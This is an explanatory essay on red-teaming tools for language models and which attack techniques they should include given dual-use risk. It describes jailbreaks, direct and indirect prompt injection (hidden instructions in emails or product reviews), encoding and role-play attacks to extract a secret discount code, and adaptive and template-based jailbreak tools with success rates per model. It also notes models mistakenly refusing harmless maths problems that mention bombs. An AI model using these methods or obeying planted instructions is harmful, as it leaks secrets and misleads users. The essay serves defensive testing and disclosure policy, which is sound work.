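# Which attack techniques AI red-teaming tools should include, given dual-use risk

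## How red-teaming tools work and why their contents can be misused

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find its failures before other people exploit them. The term comes from warfare and cybersecurity, where a red team plays the enemy against its own side. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues explain in *garak* (2024) that testers of large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) try to draw out undesirable behaviour by interacting with the model, usually in conversation.

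A person can do all of this by hand. But Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) reports that this volume had made fully manual testing impractical. Red teams therefore use tools, which are software or benchmarks that run attacks against an AI system and record which ones succeed. These tools have to contain attacks or a way to generate them. Three widely used ones, garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo, are free to download, and anyone who downloads them can use them against someone else's system. Their makers therefore have to decide which attacks to include.

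### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and often add filters that check inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce content that these safeguards would normally block. Asking the model to play a character who has no rules is a familiar example.

Prompt injection instead targets the application that a company has built around a model. The company usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as "you are a helpful financial assistant". A prompt injection is text that makes the application follow an attacker's instructions rather than the company's. The attacker can type the text in (direct injection) or plant it in material that the system will read, such as a web page or a file (indirect injection). Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an attack on an assistant that summarises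 a user's emails. A scammer sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant's summary then shows a malicious link to the user, who has done nothing unusual.

Prompt injection works because an LLM receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre disputes the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, arguing that LLMs are "inherently confusable", so builders can lower the risk and limit the damage but cannot remove the flaw. If that is right, a toolmaker who withholds an injection technique until a complete fix exists may never release it.

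The two terms overlap in practice. NIST classifies jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompting attack, and a single message can both override a system prompt and get around a model's training.

How a developer releases a model also affects what an attacker can do with it. Many companies keep a model on their own servers and sell access, which lets them change the model or its filters when somebody finds a weakness. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model). The developer can publish a better version but cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded. Open weights also let attackers use the model's internals to compute which input will produce a chosen output. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that these methods typically need full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not give.

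### One test run

Suppose an online shop has an assistant built on an LLM. The system prompt contains a staff discount code and an instruction never to reveal it, and the shop's developer wants to know how reliably the assistant follows that instruction.

She starts with a seed request, which asks directly for the forbidden thing ("What is the discount code?"), and writes it in five wordings. She then picks three techniques, which are general methods of attack that don't depend on particular wording: role-play, translation into another language, and encoding, which rewrites the request in another notation such as Morse code. The software can apply these for her. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes components called converters, some of which swap letters or apply a cipher, while others use a second LLM to rephrase or translate. Which techniques are worth running depends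 on the target. A small model may not understand an encoded request at all, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, in which case the test is wasted effort.

Applying a technique to a seed request produces an attack prompt, the finished text that the tool sends. Putting five wordings in three disguises each gives 15 attack prompts, and the five plain originals, included for comparison, bring the total to 20. An LLM can answer the same message differently each time, so she sends each prompt ten times, for 200 attempts.

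Next, a judge decides whether each reply gives away the code. The simplest judge is a program that searches the reply for the code, but it misses a code spelled out with gaps between the letters. An LLM judge will catch that, but it may also accept a code that the assistant made up. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and found LLM judges in over half of the tools that run tests. None of the tools explicitly provided for human scoring, and their documentation did not discuss how reliable the automatic scores were.

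Last comes the count. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as having produced the forbidden result. Say the run comes out like this:

| Technique | Attempts | Code revealed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Translation | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Role-play | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| Encoding | 50 | 14 | 28% |
| All | 200 | 18 | 9% |

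The headline attack success rate is 18 ÷ 200, or 9%, but it depends as much on the attacks, the counting and the judge as on the system under test. Without the encoding attacks, it would be 4 ÷ 150, or about 2.7%. If five of the 18 "revealed" codes were made up, it would fall to 13 ÷ 200, or 6.5%. If the 18 successes came from seven different attack prompts, then 7 of 20 prompts, or 35%, worked at least once in ten tries. Because the secret needs to leak only once, 35% is arguably the figure the shop should worry about.

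All the attacks in this run are static, meaning the developer fixed them in advance and they don't change with the assistant's replies. An adaptive attack changes in response to the target's answers or defences. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes a simple adaptive loop in which the software sends an attack and evaluates the reply. If the attack failed, the software generates a follow-up based on what has happened so far, and it repeats this until an attack succeeds or it has used all its attempts.

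Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried an adaptive attacker on a problem very close to the shop's. Gandalf, a public game made by the company Lakera, is a chatbot that guards a password through ten levels of increasing difficulty. The researchers described the goal to another LLM, GPT-4o, which then talked to Gandalf and revised its messages as it went, so nobody had to write the individual attack prompts. GPT-4o extracted the passwords of levels 1 to 4, which are the easier levels. Gandalf also kept no memory of earlier messages, which the researchers say left it open to persistent probing.

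The attacking model does not have to be strong. Derczynski and colleagues trained GPT-2, an old and small model, on conversations that had previously led other models to give toxic replies, then had it talk to seven target models. The share of toxic output ranged from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B.

### Threat models and the kinds of tool

The shop's test assumed that the opponent was a customer typing into the chat window to get the code. That assumption is part of a threat model, which describes the system, who might cause it to fail, how, through which weakness and with what harm. According to CSET, every other choice in a red-teaming exercise depends on the threat model, because it determines which tests are fair and what counts as a failure.

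The same assistant needs a different test when the threat model changes. Suppose it also reads product reviews, and a fraudster posts a review with hidden instructions that send customers to a fake payment page. The 200 attempts above don't test for this, so even a score of 0% in the chat window would not show that the assistant resists this attack. A threat model also need not involve an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues also test for failures that ordinary users stumble on, and they think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches such a user than when it reaches someone who worked to get it.

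A threat model also needs a rule for the system to break. Derczynski and colleagues write that "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode". For example, revealing a shop's discount code is a failure only if the shop has forbidden it.

Every red-teaming tool has a threat model partly built in, through the inputs it supports, the attacks it includes and the skills its users need.

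Scanners come with a library of ready-made attacks. The best known is garak, which is open-source and backed by the chipmaker NVIDIA. The user names a model and picks from a set of probes. Each probe tests for one kind of vulnerability and may send thousands of prompts, and software detectors then check the replies. A separate "hitlog" records each successful prompt and the model's reply. Derczynski and colleagues built garak for security staff who know how to test ordinary software but have little experience with AI. CSET describes garak as static and centred on prompt injection. That is too narrow, because garak also has probes for invented software packages and leaked training data, and its project page lists adaptive probes as well as static ones. But many of the probes follow a set plan, so CSET's description may fit a quick run fairly well.

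Microsoft's PyRIT is a framework for building attacks. Professional red teamers who can write Python use it to assemble tests from interchangeable parts: prompts, converters, targets, scorers, and an attack that ties them together. They also choose much of the threat model. For example, Microsoft's documentation describes using a storage account that a model will later read from as the target, which lets a team test for indirect injection. Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, leaves even more to the user, since red teams must bring their own test data. A framework that contains no attacks is of little use to an attacker or to a shop developer who has no attacks of her own.

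Promptfoo is an application tester that lets developers check their product before and after each change. Developers configure it with their application's purpose and policies. It separates the steps of a test run more cleanly than garak does. According to Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies*, plugins generate the harmful inputs and strategies determine how to deliver them, so a plugin supplies something like a seed request and a strategy is a technique. (Promptfoo calls the finished attack prompt a "probe", which is garak's word for a whole test.) Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, claim in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used it. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying the company, and Promptfoo's code repository now describes it as part of OpenAI and still open source.

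Scored benchmarks are for people who want to compare systems, mainly researchers and the companies that train models. A benchmark gives every model the same prompts, judges the replies in the same way and reports a score. Reusing the same prompts makes the scores comparable, but it also lets developers train against them, which is one reason some benchmark makers keep part of the set hidden. The attacks also go stale unless somebody maintains them. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that benchmarks measure harms somebody has already defined, whereas red teaming can find new ones. Derczynski and colleagues call it pointless to treat garak's results as a benchmark, because each user configures the run differently.

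### The dual-use problem

The owner of a website that publishes leaked discount codes could run the same software against the shop's assistant and get the same table. The encoding row would show him where the assistant is weak, and the log would contain the exact messages that worked. The developer can use that log to decide what to repair, but the website owner can use the messages to attack the assistant. The tool is dual-use because it can help someone protect a system or abuse it without any changes to the software.

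Tool developers acknowledge this risk. Derczynski and colleagues accept that releasing garak "may initially allow malicious users to more successfully target LLMs", but expect a safer ecosystem in the longer run because people will report and fix what they find. Lopez Munoz and colleagues praise PyRIT because it "lowers the barrier to entry" for running attacks. They have security researchers in mind, but PyRIT also makes attacks easier for everyone else. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that PyRIT can automatically jailbreak a target with the help of uncensored versions of powerful models. These are statements of expectation and intent, with no measurement of how much the tools have helped attackers.

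Leaving attacks out also carries a risk. If the tool's maker had dropped encoding as too risky, the shop's developer would have seen 2.7%, perhaps thought it tolerable, and opened the assistant to the public without testing its largest weakness. The website owner might have known about encoding anyway.

The maker of a red-teaming tool must decide, among other things, which techniques to include and how much detail to give. A common approach is to include only techniques that are already publicly documented. The tool can describe a technique in general terms, provide code that applies it to any request, or supply finished attack prompts. The choice of detail is different for adaptive attacks, because the maker publishes a program that writes new prompts, so there is no list from which to remove the most dangerous ones.

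A maker can also choose whether to add a new attack immediately or wait until the affected developer has had a chance to respond. For an open-weight model, however, no response will reach the copies already in circulation.

Developers also have to decide who can use their tools. Derczynski and colleagues ask people to use garak only with proper authorisation, but anyone can download it without proving they have it. OpenAI now offers both Promptfoo, which remains open to everyone, and a managed service for enterprise customers. According to OpenAI's *Red teaming* page, these customers may submit only code and other assets that they own or have express authorisation to test.

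## The parts of an attack and what each gives away

A toolmaker who says her tool "includes encoding" could mean that she named encoding in a list of risks, shipped a program that encodes any request, or published the log of messages that got the discount code out of the shop's assistant. All of these help defenders and save attackers some work, but in very different amounts. A rule about which techniques to include therefore also needs to cover how much of each to release.

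The table splits an attack into nine layers, with the shop test as the example.

| Layer | In the shop test | What a defender needs it for | What an attacker saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category name | "Encoding" | Planning tests, labelling incidents | Almost nothing |
| Prose description | A paragraph on why encoding gets past the assistant | Understanding the weakness and designing a fix | Discovering the method |
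| Template | A fixed message with a gap for the request | Running one attack on many requests | Trial and error over wording |
| Code | The converter that encodes any request | Testing at scale, and again after each change | Programming time |
| Finished attack prompt | One of the 20 messages | Checking that a particular fix works | All of the work, while the message still succeeds |
| Seed request | "What is the discount code?" | Setting a baseline, comparing systems | Little, since he knows what he wants |
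| Harmful output | A reply containing the code | Checking the judge, proving that the failure is real | The attack itself |
| Automated judge | The program that looks for the code | Scoring thousands of replies | Checking replies himself |
| Results by system | "Encoding works in 28% of attempts on this assistant" | Deciding what to repair or which model to buy | Looking for a weak target |

The layers are not strictly ordered from safe to dangerous. The seed request is well down the list but gives away very little, while the next row, a reply containing the code, makes the rest of the attack unnecessary. A layer's usefulness also changes over time. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model update can make previously effective prompts obsolete. A finished prompt is therefore most useful on the day it is released,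 unless the target is an open-weight model, because people can keep running the old copy. A description stays useful for longer because people can write new prompts from it.

### From a description to a working attack

Describing an attack in prose may be risky even if no code is released. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns published jailbreak papers into running code. One LLM agent plans the program, another writes it, and a third checks it against the plan. The system took 28.2 minutes per attack on average.

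The success rates of the 30 rebuilt attacks differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points in either direction, which is fairly small. On net, they were only 0.26 points higher on average, because attacks that came out too strong offset those that came out too weak. The agents could consult the original researchers' code for 22 of the attacks but had only the paper for the other eight.

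So a toolmaker who withholds the code for a fully published attack probably delays a capable attacker by less than an hour. But a paper usually contains more than a prose description. Fang and colleagues have the planning agent copy templates word for word, because the logic of many jailbreaks is in the template, and they warn that small deviations can change how an attack behaves. Some of the eight papers may well have printed complete templates. The experiment suggests that code adds little once the template is public, but it doesn't show how far an agent would get with a paragraph of plain prose.

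Wang and colleagues tested how much templates add using UniAttack, a tool that keeps condensed techniques in one library and templates in another. Its seed requests come from AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. When they built prompts from the condensed techniques alone, the success rate fell from 35.57% to 9% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, but only from 96.35% to 83.34% against the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. For these two models, at least, templates mattered much more against the better-defended one.

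They also report that UniAttack needs only 1.01 to 2.81 calls to a model per successful attack. This is 1 divided by the success rate (for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1 ÷ 0.3557 = 2.81), so it counts the final messages but not the work of building and testing templates. The figure therefore overstates UniAttack's efficiency relative to methods that run a new search for each request, but it is a reasonable estimate of how many calls somebody needs if they receive the templates ready-made.

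A collection of techniques is also worth more when it comes with a record of what works. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*, describe MemoAttack, an adaptive tool that stores the methods it has tried and uses past results to choose among them. They tested it on the model Qwen3.5 with 150 harmful requests, and then removed parts of it:

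| Version of MemoAttack | Requests that succeeded | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93.33% | 12.06 |
| Stored methods, picked at random | 78.67% | 25.97 |
| No stored methods | 72.00% | 25.44 |

Knowing which method to pick reduced the number of attempts per success, while the store on its own did not. A toolmaker who publishes success rates next to each technique therefore gives away more than a list of techniques. Filling the store at the start also took 1,145 attempts, which anyone with a filled copy could skip.

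### The harm sought and the method used

The hazard is the harm an attacker wants, and the attack is the method of getting it. The two vary independently. In the shop example, the same role-play template could be used to ask for the discount code or for other customers' home addresses. A toolmaker can publish a method with mild seed requests and either leave out the serious ones or keep them for vetted testers, as makers may want to do for weapons and child-abuse content.

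But a result for one hazard may be very weak evidence about another. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) tried one technique on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 20 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, sending each request ten times. GPT-5.4 refused all 20 when asked plainly, but the technique succeeded in 75% of attempts for harassment, 33% for fraud, 12% for weapons and 2% for violence. The researchers suspect that safety training covers physical harm more heavily than social harm.

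These categories are small, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. The harassment figure rests on two requests, and the four requests under "illegal activity" ranged from 0% to 100%. But the choice of requests clearly matters. A tester would have judged GPT-5.4 highly vulnerable from the harassment requests alone and nearly immune from the violent ones alone. The technique also succeeded in all 50 attempts on five requests that the researchers had picked themselves, but in 48 of 200 on the HarmBench set.

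Mild seed requests can show that a technique works on a model. To find out whether the model would help with something seriously harmful, somebody has to test a seriously harmful request, though the toolmaker need not ship that request to everyone.

### Tests that use no harmful request

Prompt injections are often easier to test safely than jailbreaks, because many don't depend on beating a refusal. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026), who works at the security company Preamble, offers a scheme for labelling and comparing injections. It divides an injection into seven components, of which the payload (the instruction that the attacker wants the system to carry out) is only one. It also distinguishes alignment bypass, where the attacker gets a model to do something it would otherwise refuse, from capability abuse, where the attacker gets an AI agent to misuse permissions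 it already has. Capability abuse involves no refusal. In the EchoLeak attack, for instance, data could leak from Microsoft's Copilot assistant through access that Copilot already had.

A tester can therefore replace the payload with a harmless marker action. The shop's developer could plant a product review that asks the assistant to end its answer with the word "pineapple". If the word appears, the assistant has followed a stranger's instructions, and she has learned this without sending anyone to a fake payment page.

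But a marker can overstate the danger. An assistant that adds a silly word might still refuse to recommend an unknown payment site, or a link filter might block the site. She can get closer to the real threat with a dummy payment page that the shop controls.

This doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak test needs a request that the model refuses. If a model will say "pineapple" when asked directly, getting it to say the word through role-play doesn't show that the jailbreak works.

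Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making harmless topics forbidden. They told or trained models to refuse questions about maths or biology, applied eight jailbreaks, and checked the answers. (The biology questions came from a test of biosecurity knowledge, so the maths is the cleaner harmless stand-in.) Maths has two advantages over a request for, say, bomb instructions. Anyone can check the answer, and the researchers can compare it with what the model could do before it learned to refuse. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

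jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions the model answers. If a model solves 90% of the problems before a jailbreak and 45% of those it answers afterward, the tax is (90 − 45) ÷ 90, or 50%.

All the jailbreaks got past the ban on maths, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. It fell very little with some methods and severely with others that rewrite the request heavily, even where their success rates were similar. So a jailbreak can get past a refusal without getting a useful answer, and a harmless test can measure how much accuracy is lost. Other researchers have taken up the method, and *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (2026) reuses one of the models that refuse maths.

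The rate at which jailbreaks get past an instruction not to answer maths questions is weak evidence of how they would do against a model's real safeguards, because such an instruction is a much weaker barrier than a large company's safety training. Even with no attack, the smallest of the models that Nikolić and colleagues instructed in this way refused only 69.5% of the maths questions.

To get closer to real safeguards, the researchers also reworded school maths problems to mention dangerous things, as in "1 bomb + 1 bomb". Claude 3.5 Haiku, with no special instructions, refused 92.8% of them. To check that the rewording had not spoiled the maths, they then made a second version about unicorns and other unusual but innocent things, and kept only problems whose innocent version the model solved. The refusals in this test are real but mistaken, since adding up bombs harms nobody. A model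 with better judgment would answer, so the tester would have no refusal to get around.

Another option is to put a harmful request and a harmless counterpart into the same template and compare the replies. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) does this with four kinds of role-play, but cautions that nobody has independently validated the counterparts. One was still harmful and another was malformed. Dropping both pairs changed the measured effects by at most 0.81 percentage points, so the errors mattered little here, but they show that toolmakers need to check counterparts before publishing them as safe.

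### What three papers published

Three jailbreak papers from 2026 drew the line between these layers in different places.

Zhang and colleagues report MemoAttack's overall success rates and how much searching it required, but leave out the harmful goals, the successful prompts and the replies. They argue that testers should treat prompts, logs and stored methods as sensitive, and that any public release should be sanitised and access-controlled. Withholding the goals does little, because they come from AdvBench, which anyone can download. The paper also links to an anonymised codebase. Its results suggest that the most valuable thing to protect would be a filled store of methods with its record of what worked.

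Polyakov and Kuznetsov reveal more. They print the template but remove or shorten the harmful examples inside it. They cut GPT-5.4's replies from 500 to 600 words to two or three steps, further obscure the details of a weapons example, and offer full replies on request for legitimate research. They informed OpenAI before publishing. The attack failed in all 50 attempts when they ran it without any examples, so the redaction leaves an attacker some work to do, though nobody has measured how much.

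They defend printing the structure by arguing that anyone with ordinary access to the model can run the attack, so secrecy would protect little. This inference seems too quick to me, because someone who can run an attack may not be able to find one.

 The researchers made 1,550 attempts to work out which version succeeds most often, and readers of the paper get the answer without making any.

Wang and colleagues are the most open of the three. They link to a public UniAttack artifact and print the instructions for the LLM that condenses attacks and writes the templates. Someone with those instructions can produce new templates after the old ones stop working. None of the paper's eight sections discusses ethics or what to withhold.

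### What a judge gives away

A judge seems to be the most defensive part of a red-teaming tool, since it only reads replies. Judges are also hard to get right. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that early studies often searched replies for set phrases. A reply can avoid an explicit refusal and still be useless, and it can contain toxic language without answering the request. *JailMeter* (2026) compares eight judging methods on the same data and finds large differences. HarmBench's method had a precision of 52.68%, so nearly half of the replies it counted as successful jailbreaks were not.

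Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a stricter judge called SEAV. It splits a reply into steps, checks each step against web sources, and checks that the steps are in a workable order. They ran it on samples of replies that four public datasets label as successful jailbreaks. SEAV rejected 22.1% to 51.0% of the samples from three datasets and none from the fourth. On 154 replies in which models gave deliberately false answers, SEAV still counted 42.2% as successes, while five other methods counted 57% to 96%.

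Defenders need an accurate judge to identify which failures matter, but attackers can use one too. How much an attacker gains depends on whether they could check the reply themselves. An attacker who wants a discount code can try it at the checkout, but one who wants dangerous technical instructions may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. A judge that verifies each step would supply the expertise they lack.

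Wu and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries could use SEAV's feedback to refine their attacks, but believe the defensive benefits outweigh this risk. They recommend access controls for production systems, but have put SEAV's code and prompts online for anyone to download. Judging about 1,000 replies costs roughly $200, so the price won't stop many people.

Some judges also contain dangerous material. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) describes a judge that compares replies with reference answers, and a good reference answer to a harmful request is itself harmful.

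A toolmaker can limit these risks by shipping a cruder judge for tests that don't need a precise one. Wu and colleagues note that for some requests, such as those for child sexual abuse material, any reply other than a refusal is a failure, accurate or not. A judge for those tests only has to recognise refusals, which an attacker can do by reading the reply. Withholding the judge altogether is harder with an adaptive tool, which uses the judge's verdicts to decide what to try next.

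The judge's verdicts are compiled into a table of results, and attackers can also use the model names in that table. Polyakov and Kuznetsov ran their technique against ten OpenAI models in 1,699 attempts. Six models never complied. GPT-4.1 complied in 14.9% of attempts, and at least once for each of the five requests tested. GPT-5.4 complied in only 1.7% of attempts, but still answered three of the five requests at least once. OpenAI can use the comparison to find out which of its training methods resisted the technique, and customers can use it to choose a model. An attacker can use it to go straight to GPT-4.1. Replacing the names with letters would remove that shortcut, but customers would no longer know which models to avoid.

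## "Publicly documented" as the rule for inclusion

A toolmaker who worries about misuse can start by including only techniques that are already described in a source anyone can read. The encoding attack on the shop's assistant would qualify, because papers and blog posts describe encoding at length. This rule would exclude a technique that one of the developer's colleagues found last week and told nobody about.

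The rule covers techniques, so it doesn't settle whether to ship code, finished prompts or a log of what worked. It also leaves open which sources count and how fully they must describe the attack.

### Versions of the rule

The narrowest version of the rule counts only research papers, including preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review. Papers have named authors, a date and usually some measurement of how well the attack works. But a jailbreak that spreads through a forum is excluded until a researcher writes it up. For one experiment in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) drew 17 jailbreaks from social media and websites such as jailbreakchat.com as well as from papers.

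A wider version of the rule adds reports by practitioners, such as blog posts and talks by professional testers. garak's *Writing a Probe*, a guide to adding attacks to the scanner, shows why this matters. Its example is a group of probes that try to make an LLM produce control codes for a computer terminal. The reading list for these probes has a newsletter post, a YouTube video, two other web posts and an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, but no academic paper.

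The widest version accepts anything in circulation, including forum threads and social media posts.

Another version requires that somebody has used the technique in a real attack. The US non-profit MITRE applies this standard to ATT&CK, its catalogue of the methods that intruders use against computer systems. MITRE's *Contribute* excludes hypothetical techniques, proofs of concept that exist only in a lab, and behaviour seen only in red-team exercises. MITRE also gives priority to submissions with clear public references. A technique used in a real attack may be known only to the attacker and the victim, and a famous paper may describe an attack that no criminal has tried.

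The ATT&CK standard suits a catalogue of what adversaries do better than it suits a red-teaming tool, because the tool could test for an attack only after someone had suffered it.

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue for AI systems, seems to have a looser standard than ATT&CK. Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS™* (2025), a directory entry, describes ATLAS as drawing on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by AI red teams and security groups. A convincing demonstration could therefore be enough for ATLAS but not for ATT&CK. That makes sense for a younger field, where waiting for confirmed attacks would leave the catalogue with few entries.

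*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter ATLAS techniques by maturity, to tell emerging threats from established ones. Maintainers can therefore include a speculative technique without presenting it as proven. The project has also written code that runs prompt-injection scenarios against chatbots, and plans to release it publicly. A loose standard for inclusion does little harm when a catalogue only describes attacks, but the choice of what to include becomes more serious when the catalogue also supplies code to carry them out.

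### What current tools do

garak has the most explicit rule of the red-teaming tools compared here. A new probe must be novel, demonstrated and substantial. Novel means different from the probes garak already has, so an attack that has been famous for years can still be novel. Demonstrated means that a research article or experiments show the probe unlocking something that stayed locked without it. Substantial means enough varied prompts for a meaningful score, with thirty as a reasonable minimum.

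Contributors should also link to a good reference, which can be a paper, a blog post or a social media post, in that order of preference. The guide justifies being selective by maintainers' review time and users' computing resources. It doesn't mention misuse, so this requirement has a different purpose even though it looks like the widest version of the rule. The experiments can also be the contributor's own, so the demonstration doesn't have to be public beforehand. garak's general instructions ask contributors to give the source of any code or other resources they didn't create, which implies that they may submit their own.

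In *Jailbreaking LLMs*, Promptfoo co-founder Webster writes that all the techniques in his guide are publicly known, that many have appeared in academic papers, and that many have been used to train defences. He is describing the guide, not the Promptfoo software. The use of techniques to train defences is more reassuring than publicity alone, because it means some developers have already had a chance to respond.

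The security company SpecterOps released Jailbreaker, an application for running and comparing jailbreak tests, in June 2026. The announcement, *Jailbreaker* (Gupta, 2026), lists techniques including role-play, encoding, direct and indirect prompt injection, and several adaptive attacks. Some of the adaptive attacks, such as PAIR and TAP, come from academic papers. The announcement gives no rule for choosing techniques. SpecterOps says it will occasionally share new techniques from its own research after appropriate review, so it doesn't intend to limit itself to what others have published.

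Red teamers assemble their own attacks from PyRIT's parts, so a rule for its built-in attacks would cover only some of the attacks people run with it.

| Tool | What its makers or others say about selection | Closest version of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| garak | New to the tool, shown to work, enough prompts to score; reference preferably a paper, then a blog or social media post | Anything in circulation, plus evidence that it works |
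| PyRIT | Supplies parts that users can combine or extend | Users decide for the attacks they build |
| Promptfoo | Webster calls every technique in his guide publicly known, but doesn't extend the claim to the software | Papers and other public sources, for the guide only |
| Jailbreaker | Gupta lists the techniques and promises new ones after review | No rule stated |
| MITRE ATLAS | Civic Tech Field Guide mentions observed attacks and realistic demonstrations | Real attacks, widened to include demonstrations |

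So these tools don't share a standard, and a maker who calls a technique "publicly documented" needs to explain what that means.

### The argument for the rule

The case for including public techniques usually goes like this:

1. The technique is already public.
2. Repeating it therefore teaches attackers little.
3. Including it gives defenders a test.
4. So including it is justified.

Souly and colleagues gave an early, explicit version of this rule when they released StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests with a judge that scores how useful each reply would be to an attacker. They used it to compare 37 jailbreaks on three models. In their ethics statement, they accept that the comparison could help someone attack more effectively, but consider the risk low "since all of these techniques were already publicly available". They conclude that better evaluation is worth the small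 expected damage.

They also make assumptions about the stakes. As far as they knew in 2024, jailbreaks had caused only minor reputational damage to technology companies, and uses such as terrorism were hypothetical. They add that anyone can download models without safety training, but these were less capable than the leading closed models, so most of the danger came from jailbreaking the closed ones. These judgments were about 2024 models, and a toolmaker can't assume they hold for later ones.

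The argument for this rule rests on marginal uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a release gives attackers beyond what they already have. If a technique is public, the uplift should be small. But each step of the argument depends on something that public documentation alone doesn't establish.

If a tool includes a technique because it is already public, that has to be true of whatever the tool releases. If a paper describes encoding in a paragraph and the tool ships a tested template, the template was not already public. The comparison of 37 jailbreaks by Souly and colleagues has the same problem. The jailbreaks may all have been public, but the ranking was new. They found that a few jailbreaks worked very well and most gave poor answers, which saves an attacker from trying the poor ones. That the techniques were public doesn't show that the ranking was harmless.

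Including a publicly documented technique in a red-teaming tool teaches attackers little only if the people who might misuse the tool already know the technique or would easily find it. A technique can be public but appear only in an obscure post that few people will read.

Souly and colleagues use a more demanding standard for their harmful requests than for their jailbreaks. They chose requests that a non-expert with access to Google could answer fully in under an hour. They compare releasing the benchmark with a world in which Google and ChatGPT exist but researchers share no outputs. A toolmaker could apply the same test to techniques by asking whether someone who wants the shop's discount code, and has never heard of encoding attacks, could find out about them and use one within an hour. That person probably could, because guides like Webster's are online, but probably couldn't do the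 same with a technique described only in a long thread on a small forum.

A tool might help even attackers who know a technique, by making the technique easier to run. The argument depends on this effect being small too.

Including an attack gives defenders a useful test only if the attack works on at least one system, and a published success rate is weak evidence that it does. One paper claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. A toolmaker who included the attack because of that paper could have given defenders a test that measured very little. garak's requirement that a probe be demonstrated reduces this risk, but only if the experiments check the quality of the answers.

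Defenders must also be able to act on the result. Some evidence suggests that developers respond to public attacks. Two versions of GCG, a method that computes strings of text to attach to a request, worked against GPT-3.5 Turbo but not against GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. Souly and colleagues suggest that the newer models may have been trained against such strings. But they didn't test this explanation, and other differences between the models could explain why the attacks failed.

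Including a publicly documented technique is justified only if the release helps defenders more than it helps attackers. A little extra help for attackers is easy to accept if the technique gets a model to reveal a shop's discount code. The same amount of help could be too much if the technique got a model to assist with a weapon, even though the technique would be equally public in both cases.

### Attacks that somebody will find anyway

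A separate argument covers unpublished attacks. If an attack is simple, other people will discover it soon, so leaving it out of a tool gives only brief protection. Polyakov and Kuznetsov used a similar argument to defend printing their template.

An attack that is simple to run may still be hard to find, as Polyakov and Kuznetsov's 1,550 attempts suggest. Most tricks look obvious once explained, so the people who found an attack can't easily judge how long others would take to find it.

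The argument that somebody will find a technique anyway also depends on timing, and supports immediate release only if attackers would find it soon. Suppose the affected developer needs two months to fix the problem. If attackers would take twelve months to find the technique, publishing it today gives them two months of use they wouldn't otherwise have had. If they would find it next week, waiting for the fix prevents only a week of misuse, while publishing now lets other defenders start testing. For an open-weight model, the fix would not reach existing copies, so even a long delay would eventually leave them exposed.

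One way to estimate how soon others will find an attack is to look for duplicate reports. If three unconnected people report the same attack to a developer within a month, more people will probably find it soon. A single report is much less informative.

A maker who accepts both arguments will exclude only the few attacks that are both unpublished and hard to find. Known attacks qualify because they are public, and simple unpublished ones qualify because they soon will be. The maker still has to judge which unpublished attacks are hard to find.

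### Hard cases

Every version of the rule except the one based on real attacks would include a technique published in a paper without code. But the tool might then be the first place where anyone can download working code. The attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt suggest that this matters little if the paper prints the template. If the paper gives only an outline, the toolmaker has to fill in details that may never have been public, so it would be more accurate to call the idea documented and the tool's version new.

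A post read by fifty people qualifies under the widest version of the rule, and garak accepts social media posts as references. But a popular tool could bring the technique to thousands of people, most of whom would never have seen the post. Who reads it also matters, since fifty readers on a forum for people who sell jailbreaks may be more significant than five thousand casual readers elsewhere. A second, independent source would be better evidence than the number of readers that the technique has spread.

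Suppose a tester privately reports an attack to the shop and somebody posts the report online. The papers-only version of the rule excludes the attack, at least until a researcher writes about it, while the widest version allows it immediately. If attackers are already sharing the report, leaving the attack out of the tool mainly hurts defenders who haven't seen it. But if the post disappeared after an hour, a tool that includes the attack could become the main way it spreads. The tool's maker therefore has to find out how far the leak went.

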